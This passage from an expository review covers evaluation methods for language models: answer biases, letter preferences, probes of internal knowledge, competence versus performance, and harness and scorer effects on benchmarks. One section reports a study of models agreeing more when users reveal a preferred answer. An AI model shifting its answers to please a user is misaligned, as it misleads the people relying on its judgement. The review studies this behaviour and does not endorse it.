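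The direction of the bias varies in other recent studies too. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, found that the bias of 16 open models varied widely, whereas people usually lean toward yes. Yu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, observed a lean toward no on complex reasoning tasks. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models simulating human responses gave more negative judgments with two options than on a continuous scale. A researcher who used such models in place of survey respondents could not correct the models' answers with the adjustments that work for people. Better prompts may help, as Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, report that simple prompting strategies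 reduce the instability across wordings.

### Asking for confirmation

People often ask a question that already contains the answer they hope for, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?". Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. The models could reply only yes or no. He asked about both options in each decision, so a model's preference for the name Luna cancels out. The decisions have no correct answer, so a change in the answers must come from the wording.

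| Neutral question | "Yes" to neutral question | "Yes" with "right?" | "Yes" with "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

The tentative "maybe?" drew more agreement than the confident "right?" in nearly every model and in all three wordings. Luna and Willow can't both be the better choice, so 68% looks like agreement with two incompatible claims, unless models may be taking "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" to ask whether Luna might be better, which could be true of both names. The wording in the last row is less open to that reading, because someone could reasonably go with either name, and the gap there is smaller, at 21 points instead of 27.

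Whether models seem to resist the word "right?" depends on the neutral question used for comparison. Older models tended to agree slightly more with the "right?" version than with "Is Luna the better choice?", while newer models tended to agree less. The difference was +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Both older and newer models agreed less with the "right?" version than with "Should I go with Luna?". Parikh explains that when a change in wording raises agreement with the neutral question by 10 points, agreement with the "right?" version rises by only about 6, so the apparent resistance grows by about 4. A study that used only one neutral question could therefore find resistance or no resistance in the same models, depending on the question chosen.

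Parikh also replaced yes and no with the letters A and B. Of the 49 models that had clearly agreed less under the tag, 48 still did. The models that had agreed more under the tag lost most of that extra agreement, so part of what looked like giving in to the user was a habit of saying "yes". The extra agreement fell from 32 points to 4 in MythoMax and from 16 to 0 in Qwen 2.5 72B.

When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. That wording reveals the user's preference at least as clearly as "right?" does, so the newer models are not simply resisting pressure. The tag itself seems to matter, and "correct?" had much the same effect. The test did not include people for comparison, and a "no" may be a refusal to judge. Of 47 longer replies that opened with "no", a human coder read 24 as refusals or as "it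 depends".

### When "yes" means "I do not agree"

A "yes" can be ambiguous when the question is negative. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "Yes" or "No." In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") normally confirms the negative, and German and French have special words, *doch* and *si*, for rejecting it.

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. They varied the form of the question ("Was what Finn did wrong?", "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), the moral term in it ("wrong" or "right") and the form of the reply. Depending on the condition, the model wrote a free sentence, began with a verdict word, began with yes or no, or gave a letter that stood for a statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did". The researchers classified many replies twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening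 word and once by having another model judge the whole sentence.

After plain questions, the reading of a reply's opening word conflicted with the reading of its full sentence in 3.3% of cases. Stronger judges agreed with the opening word in about half of these conflicts, so the true rate is lower. After negative questions, the readings conflicted in 31.3% of cases, and the stronger judges agreed with the reading of the sentence at least 93% of the time. The full sentences ranked the stories almost exactly as free answers did, with a median correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.67 between the opening words and their own sentences. Reading only the first word would have wrongly suggested that negation had changed the models' moral judgments.

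A separate rule for each language wouldn't be enough to interpret "yes" and "no". In English, after "Don't you think it was wrong?", the models used "yes" to affirm the named term and "no" to deny it 99% of the time. After "Do you not agree?" and similar questions, they did so only 22% of the time. The models also used the words differently from each other on the same Japanese question. No people answered questions about these stories under the same conditions, so it is unclear how closely the models follow human habits.

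In plain questions with yes-no answers, models were on average 22 points less likely to judge an act wrong when the question named "wrong" than when it named "right", because they leaned toward "no". When the same kind of question offered lettered statements, they leaned slightly the other way, toward the statement that contained the named term. If naming "wrong" had changed the judgment, it should have moved both kinds of answer in the same direction.

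### Preferences for letters and positions

Multiple-choice questions avoid the words yes and no, but models can also favor one option letter over another. Suppose a question asks for the largest planet and offers A for Saturn and B for Jupiter. A model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. When a researcher swaps the planets, so that A is Jupiter, the model gives A 90% and B 10%. It chooses A both times, but it gives A a much higher probability when A is right.

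Averaging the log odds over both orders cancels the pull of the letter, as in the formula that Song and colleagues used. The log odds for Jupiter are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 in the first order and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, which average to 0.90, a probability of 71%. Half the difference, 1.30, is the pull toward option A. In 2023, Chujie Zheng and colleagues proposed estimating this pull from a few questions with rearranged options and then removing it from the rest. Here, adding 1.30 to −0.41 corrects the wrong answer in the first order without asking the question again.

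The correction assumes that the bias is about the same for every question. It also doesn't separate the effect of a letter from the effect of its position in the list. To separate them, a researcher has to list B before A in some of the questions. Zheng and colleagues attributed the bias mainly to the letters.

Newer models still have such preferences. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found them prevalent in 12 open models on yes-no, entailment and multiple-choice questions, and proposed their own correction. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed the labels of two moral options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The models' answers changed so much that Oh and Demberg rejected the conclusions of earlier work that had used only one format.

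In the six-language study by Huang and colleagues, models slightly preferred the second option on average, by about 55% to 45%, although the preference was larger in Mistral Medium 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Huang found that Gemini models favored the first word in his yes-no test and Claude models the second, but changing the labels could reverse a model's preference. A correction estimated with one set of labels may therefore be wrong for another.

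### Competition between wordings of one answer

Researchers can avoid answer letters by giving the model only the question and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, as Hu and Frank did in their forced-choice tests. This creates a different problem, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues called surface form competition in 2021. The model divides an answer's probability among its different wordings, and the test may include only one of them.

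A multiple-choice test might ask "What do babies wear before they are toilet trained?" and offer the options "nappy" and "hat". A model trained mostly on American English could give "diaper" a probability of 60%, "nappy" 4% and "hat" 5%. It has put 64% of the probability on the right idea, but it gets the question wrong because "hat" is more probable than "nappy".

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "Answer:" with no question before it. The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer that may be rare to begin with.

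| Answer | After the question | After the neutral text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| nappy | 4% | 0.02% | 200 |
| hat | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |

The question makes "nappy" 200 times as probable and "hat" only 10 times as probable, so the corrected score favours "nappy". These numbers are invented. The correction can go wrong if the neutral text happens to make an answer unusually improbable, because that answer then gets an undeservedly high ratio. Bhatt and Ivanova describe a similar method for yes-no questions. They measure the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when the model is given no question, and subtract them from the log probabilities after the question.

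Another remedy is to show the options in the prompt, which removes a model's reason to favour "diaper" when the listed word is "nappy". The large models in the 2026 tests by Bondielli and colleagues did much better when the prompt included the options. This fits the explanation, though the options may also make the question clearer. However, showing them can bring back preferences for certain letters and positions.

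Some of the apparent sensitivity of newer models to prompts may come from how their answers are scored. According to a summary by Huang and colleagues, Andong Hua and colleagues reported in 2025 that much of the variation across prompts on English benchmarks came from rigid scoring rules rather than from the models' answers.

### The first token and the written answer

In many multiple-choice tests, the researcher compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the model's next token and records the likelier one, without letting the model write an answer. But an instruction-tuned model may be about to write a sentence instead of a letter. If "The" has a probability of 90%, "A" 5% and "B" 3%, the researcher records A, although the model would probably have written "The correct answer is B". Part of the 5% for "A" may also come from sentences that start with the article, such as "A nappy is...".

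In 2024, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found that the two measures often disagreed in instruction-tuned models. Their result matters most for tests that compare the probabilities of the answer letters without checking how much of the total probability the letters have. In the example, A and B together have 8% of the total.

This mismatch is less likely in newer models when the instruction is strict. In Braun's experiment, 99.4% of the replies to yes-no questions contained only yes or no, and 92.4% of the replies to neutral questions contained only one of the two options. However, he counted what the models wrote and did not look at probabilities. The conflicts that Huang and colleagues found after negative questions are different, because there the model did write the opening word. The error came from the scoring rule, which always took "yes" to affirm the term named in the question, even when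 the rest of the sentence denied it. A strict instruction can't prevent that error and would hide it by removing the rest of the sentence.

Letting the model answer in its own words and reading the whole reply avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what the reply means. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and used two other models to classify the replies. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and disagreed on the rest only about whether the model had committed to a decision at all. The human judges in the comprehension dispute agreed much less on the open answers, probably because a choice between two actions is easier to recognise than a correct explanation.

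### Writing an answer and choosing one

Hu and Frank treated forced choice as the less demanding test, but in 2024 Peter West and colleagues found cases where models could produce work that matched or beat people's, yet did worse than people at choosing the right answer from a set of options or answering questions about the work.

People can answer an open question with anything they know, so they can get it right and still fail a multiple-choice question on the same subject, which requires them to judge particular options. For example, someone who knows only one prime number between 50 and 60, 53, can always answer "Name a prime number between 50 and 60". Asked which of 51, 57 and 59 is prime, the same person can only guess and will be right a third of the time. If the options are 51, 53 and 57, the person will always be right.

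Which form is easier therefore depends on how many right answers there are and how tempting the wrong ones look. With the chair and the coat, there is only one right price, and a model has to find it among all possible numbers, so producing it is harder than choosing it. A story or a summary has many acceptable versions, and a writer can avoid errors by leaving out the difficult part. Picking the best of four similar summaries requires noticing such errors, so choosing can be harder. A low score on the choice still shows that being able to write a good summary doesn't guarantee being able to check one.

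Recent experiments on moral judgment compare free answers with fixed formats in newer models. Huang and colleagues found that the decisions models wrote in their own words correlated with their numerical ratings at a median of 0.87 across the dilemmas, so the models expressed much the same preferences without any options. The median correlation between free sentences and lettered statements was 0.92. These correlations measure how closely the two forms agree, but they can't show which form is harder, because moral dilemmas have no agreed right answers.

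Only 85% of the free-form answers took a clear side, compared with 99% of the lettered answers. A forced choice makes a model pick a side when it would otherwise have said that both views have merit, and its answer may reflect a slight preference or none at all. Swapping which statement goes with which letter helps to show whether the model has a preference.

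## When information inside a model counts as knowledge

Every measurement so far comes from the end of a model's calculation, either the probabilities of the next token or the words the model writes. Before that point, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. Anyone who downloads an open model can read these numbers. Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, so finding a correct answer there that never appears in the output isn't enough to show that the model knows the answer but can't express it.

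### Correct answers that a model never writes

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reported that models' internal states contain much more information about truthfulness than earlier work had recognised. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) then proposed a way to measure the difference between what a model contains and what it expresses, in *Inside-Out*. They asked versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product.

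For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the right answer if it was missing, and had another model mark every candidate as correct or incorrect. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks these candidates:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

The full definition averages K over every wording of the question, but the study used one wording to save computation. K also depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates the answer, or that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations for the question and answer together.

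One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
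| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A K of 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge, means only that every correct answer ranked above every wrong one. The probe gave all six candidates a probability below 50%, so judging each answer separately at a 50% cutoff would have rejected them all. "Volvo" also scored only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

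Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, a relative increase that would raise a K of 0.50 to 0.70. The increase was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Asking the model to verify an answer was always the best external method, and Llama's gap was small largely because this question worked well. The measured amount of hidden knowledge therefore depends partly on how good the researchers' questions are. The paper's definition requires an internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tested three.

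In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. An answer with a probability of just 0.3% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that many samples. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer, which was never sampled, above every wrong candidate. Counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1% lowers the share to 7.2%.

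Luck can't explain this, because a random ranking of 100 wrong answers and one right answer would put the right one first only 1% of the time. A difference in style might explain part of it. The added answer came from a database, while the model had written all the others, and the probe could be responding to a cleaner or more complete name. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this.

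The probe's information was somewhat useful in practice. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, this method would have been right 32.0% of the time.

### How a probe learns, and what it may learn instead

To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples and record its activations at one layer. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

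p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ the logistic function. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for a correct example and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 for an incorrect answer costs 2.3, and a p of 0.6 costs 0.9. The language model itself doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on examples that it has not seen.

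A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. When someone looks at a page of Hungarian, the pattern of light on the retina contains every letter. A powerful enough classifier could learn to translate the page from that pattern, but this wouldn't show that the person knows Hungarian. Similarly, a model's activations contain information about the input words, and a probe with enough training data might learn a rule of grammar from that information.

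In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this problem. If the real task is to read a word's part of speech, the control assigns each word to an arbitrary group, so "cat" might always belong to group 7. The researchers then train the same kind of probe to predict these groups. The activations are unlikely to represent an arbitrary grouping, so a high score shows that the probe can memorise words. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the arbitrary groups, the 97% would be poor evidence that the language model represents parts of speech.

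This risk is smaller in the study of factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned from them who makes the B58. It could still have learned a general sign of correctness, such as how familiar the answer is. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether it is true. When a false answer came from a strong association in the training data, the hidden states looked much like those for correct answers. BMW and B58 are strongly associated in this way, and the probe still ranked the answers correctly, but one example can't settle the question.

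A probe may also pick up clues that anyone could see in the text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write logical conclusions and then predicted which were correct. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item is ranked above a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For a model with 4 billion parameters, a probe reached 0.82, but predictions based on ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.95. The model's errors were easy to spot in the text because they were often fragments.

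Other language models provide a further control. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read a different model's activations on the same question. If both kinds of probe predict equally well, they may only be detecting how hard the question is.

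On the full tests, a model's own activations were little or no better than the other model's for predicting whether it would answer correctly. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so information about one model also applied to the other. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical ones. Some of the factual information therefore seems to be specific to the model. These probes used only the question, so the result concerns whether a model will answer correctly, not which answer is correct.

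### Confidence and ignorance in forecasting models

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues applied probes to a version of Qwen3-8B specialised in forecasting news events. The model gives an answer and states how likely it is to be right, but it was overconfident. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. Over 3,020 forecasts, the stated probabilities missed the true success rates by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while the probe's estimates missed by 4.4.

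The probe was no better than the model's stated probabilities at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.756 against 0.758. The stated probabilities were miscalibrated, but a fixed correction that turned 93% into 70% would probably provide most of the probe's benefit without any access to the activations. In a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe did rank forecasts better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.69, so that model's activations held information that its stated probabilities didn't reflect.

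In a related experiment on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues trained control probes on random labels and on activations paired with the wrong examples. Both scored near chance, so it is unlikely that the layout of the data revealed the labels. These controls are weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, because even a probe that memorises well can't predict a random label for each new example. They also don't distinguish knowing the answer from recognising an easy question.

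In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues made a forecasting model with 32 billion parameters answer immediately, without its usual reasoning. For 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time, and the right answer was usually missing from the model's likely candidates. The researchers conclude that confident errors of this kind reflect genuine ignorance.

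This is plausible for news that a model can't foresee. The smaller forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when an article in the prompt mentioned the answer, and about 30% of the time when none did. But the list of candidates came from the output probabilities, and such a list would also have missed the unsampled answers in the factual study. The experiment therefore shows only that the model wasn't close to giving the right answer. Researchers would have to run a probe on the missing answers to rule out any trace of them inside the model.

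### Preferences that change between layers

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, computed a probability for each answer at every layer without training a probe. They applied the model's normal output step to each layer's activations, as if the calculation had ended there.

Researchers tested 18 language models on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the capital of Illinois (Springfield, not Chicago). The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 favoured the tempting cities in its middle layers and the correct ones at the end. The small GPT-2 favoured the tempting cities throughout, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favoured the correct ones throughout. To measure these shifts, the researchers compared a model's strongest preference for the wrong answer in any layer with its final preference. If the log odds for Springfield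 fell to −3 in one layer and ended at +2, the score would be 3, because the measure counts any final value above zero as zero.

Models' preferences shifted more across their layers when questions about capitals and animal categories had a tempting answer, but this was not the case for questions about gender stereotypes or logical arguments. A second experiment, which also included image models, compared the layers with measures of people's responses, such as accuracy and speed. Combining the final probabilities with measures of how a model's preference developed predicted these responses better than the final probabilities alone.

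The resemblance is indirect, since a layer is not a moment of thought and people may hesitate for reasons that have no counterpart in a model. The OLMo result is more useful for assessing claims about hidden knowledge. Someone who read only OLMo's middle layers would have concluded that it believed Chicago was the capital. An earlier layer can hold an error that later layers correct, so it is not a more honest version of the output.

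### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. The two don't always match. Similarly, a student who knows the subject may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating.

Hu and Levy locate a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings, and treat its answers to metalinguistic prompts as less direct evidence. This view fits base models, which are trained to predict text. But "Yes" after a question is also a string, and the model computes its probability in the same way, so choosing between the two measures means choosing which strings best test competence. After instruction tuning, questions may be the better test, as they were for the largest Gemma 4 model.

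Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. A person who gets lost in a nested sentence can often recover with more time or a pencil, so we can't infer much about their grammar from the failure. A model does not get tired or distracted, and Katzir thinks its behaviour directly reflects its competence. He is right that a model gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text. But the same model can pass or fail a test depending only on the wording, and it isn't clear which result reflects its competence. The contrast with people is also weaker for reasoning models, because they use the text they write before answering much as a person uses a pencil.

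In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under fair testing conditions. They describe three kinds of factor that can hide it. The first is task demands. For example, a model may understand a letter pattern in a scrambled alphabet but fail to continue it because it can't count positions reliably. Researchers disagree about whether counting is a separate skill here or part of the reasoning.

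The second factor is a limit on computation. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal steps before it answers. In one test, someone put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what was too big. It answered the jars after few repetitions and, correctly, the glow sticks after more. The third factor is interference between processes inside the model. Researchers have found small networks trained on arithmetic that contained both a general method for solving the problem and memorised answers that disrupted that method.

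One might object that a competence so easily disrupted is just weak. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can isolate the general method and show that it works. That is a good answer for small networks where researchers have done this, but for large models the evidence is usually still missing. Without it, researchers could count any conditions under which a model passes as "fair testing conditions".

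The term "mechanistic chauvinism" describes dismissing a competence because it differs from the human one. If a model has a method for addition that works for any numbers, it can add, even if no person adds that way. By the same principle, one layer's resemblance to a human hesitation isn't grounds for crediting the model with human understanding.

In 2020, Chaz Firestone argued that people and machines should face the same constraints before anyone attributes a difference in their performance to a difference in competence. One of his examples involved images designed to fool a classifier. People seemed immune to these images, but they often picked the classifier's answer when they had to choose from the same labels it did. The same constraint may still be harder for one than the other, as with the sums that people and models solved while reading. Firestone's proposal is therefore most useful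 for rejecting bad comparisons and can't by itself show what a model knows.

### When a probe finds information that the model never uses

Suppose a probe can read from a model's activations whether an argument is valid, but the model's output would be exactly the same without this information. On Hu and Levy's view, this information would not count as competence, because no string probability depends on it. It would not count on Katzir's view either, because no behaviour depends on it. Millière and Rathkopf are also cautious, pointing out that researchers can decode features that contribute little to how a network works.

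The same standard is reasonable for people. A brain scan might show which of two similar tones someone had heard, even if the person could not tell the tones apart in any test. A psychologist would then say that the person's brain registers the difference, not that the person knows it.

To claim that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They can shift the activations along the direction the probe reads, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the answer changes as predicted. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect. The size of the shift also matters, because a very large one could put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces.

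Without an intervention, the evidence supports a more limited claim. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes are only correlational. In the factual study, picking answers by their probe scores improved accuracy, but the researchers were using the information, not the model. The study established that a simple classifier can recover correct rankings from the activations, which could help engineers build a better system whether or not that information counts as knowledge.

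### When information reaches the probabilities but not the answers

Villuri and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models on 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and told the models to answer YES or NO. They compared the written answers with the difference between the log probabilities of YES and NO, and with the predictions of a probe tested on forms of argument not included in its training data.

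| Qwen3 version (billions of parameters) | 0.6 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reply, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice of YES or NO, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Forced choice with an adjusted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Difference between YES and NO, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model answered YES every time, but it still tended to give YES a higher probability when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold alone therefore raised accuracy to 81%. In signal detection theory, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, and an unbiased respondent with that sensitivity would be right Φ(0.86), or 80%, of the time. The probe showed slightly more information inside the model, but most of the information was already in the output probabilities.

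The largest model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. This problem disappeared in the forced choice.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities but is missed because the threshold is badly placed. That is convincing for their own task, but it doesn't explain the results on factual questions, because K depends only on the order of the candidates, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. The closer comparison is between the last two rows of the table, where the difference is small. Factual recall may leave more of the model's information out of its output than logic does, or the question used to verify the facts may have been poor.

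The adjustment also needs information from outside the model, either the right answers to some items or at least the fact that half of the conclusions are valid. Subtracting the preference for YES measured on inputs without real content raised accuracy only to 55.9%. A user who has only a model that always answers YES can't use it to tell a good argument from a bad one.

The model may not have been judging logic at all. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.82, because some of the false conclusions sounded odd on their own. A second task avoided this problem by asking the model whether an ant ended at a given position after a series of moves on a grid, where no position is more plausible than another. On this task, the smallest model's probabilities were only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of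 0.59 for short paths. A model with 1.7 billion parameters is a better example of unexpressed information, since a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

Hu and Levy's position handles this case well if it includes the probabilities of the answer words. Katzir's does so only if he counts those probabilities as behaviour, in which case he largely agrees with Hu and Levy. Sensitivity on items without surface clues is enough to show that a model can tell valid from invalid conclusions. To show that it can judge arguments, researchers must also show that it sets a sensible threshold for calling a conclusion valid.

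### When a small change of prompt reveals the information

Four worked examples raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81.4%, mainly by moving its threshold for answering YES rather than by teaching it logic. Villuri and colleagues compared the YES and NO probabilities for the same items with and without the examples. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, while the share of items on which YES was more probable fell from 100% to 52%.

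A good test of any successful prompt change is whether it improved the ranking of the items or only moved the threshold. If only the threshold moved, the new prompt removed a task demand. If the ranking improved, the prompt may have supplied information or given the model more room to compute. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, it reached 90.2%, well above the 81% that a better threshold could achieve. Millière and Rathkopf would still call this competence that a limit on computation had held back. A claim about that competence should state the conditions, since even a person who can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper may be unable to do so mentally.

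Small changes in answer format can also hide information. When the labels were letters, with "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. An AUC this far below 0.5 means that the model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but reversed the letters. Swapping the labels can correct this, but moving the threshold can't.

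Some prompts give the answer away, as a news article can for a forecaster. To claim that the model already had the knowledge, researchers have to show that the added text doesn't contain it. The same prompt should work for many questions and should not help a model that wasn't trained on the relevant facts.

Researchers also have to report how many prompts they tried. On 20 yes-no questions, pure guessing gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time. Across 100 prompts whose results are independent guesses, the chance that at least one does this well is 88%. Results from different prompts for one model are not fully independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but the best of many prompts will still tend to look better than it is. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

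## Task demands in capability tests of current AI systems

AI systems in 2026 often work on a task over many steps, reasoning privately and sometimes running other programs. This creates task demands that did not arise when a model answered a single question. For example, the software that runs the test may delete the model's reasoning between steps, or the scoring program may reject a correct result. Recent models also still show preferences for "yes", "no" or a particular option. Developers of the strongest models usually keep word probabilities private, so outside evaluators mostly have to find task demands by changing the test and checking whether the score changes.

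### One model with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can take a handful of actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, its score for that level is

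[min(1.15, h/a)]².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of the past the model can see. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it becomes too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction. The table gives the scores on games that ARC Prize has not published.

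| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the harness changed the score by 36 points, and the better result also cost less ($17,332 instead of $26,098). According to its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance.

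With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness can carry forward, while a model at low effort reasons privately and loses that reasoning after each move.

This explanation is a guess, but it fits an earlier experiment, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had a record of its recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest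 in a higher score and used games that anyone can study in advance, but ARC Prize's later results on unpublished games make the finding more credible.

Whether the Standard harness underestimates Astra depends on what the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this minimal interface, and a shared interface makes companies' models easier to compare. If the test is meant to include deciding what to write down, the lower score is the relevant one. But if it is meant to measure how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game, losing its reasoning after each move is a task demand. The people who took the test did not face this demand because, although they had no notepad, they could remember why they had made their last move.

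The Provider Adapter gives Astra more support than the Standard harness does, but no hints about the games. A harness designed for particular games is harder to defend. In the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three for which the researchers had built their harnesses, so the example shows uneven transfer to new games, although ARC Prize takes it as evidence that custom harnesses do not transfer. The success also shows that the model could read the grid and use the controls. In the game it still failed, it may have lacked an ability or faced a demand that the harness did not remove.

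Mixing results from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so the change of harness accounts for 37 of the 92 points in the published comparison.

### Tests that reject correct programs

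The second case concerns the scorer. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to solve it. The solution is counted as correct if the new code passes tests that the model can't see.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems:

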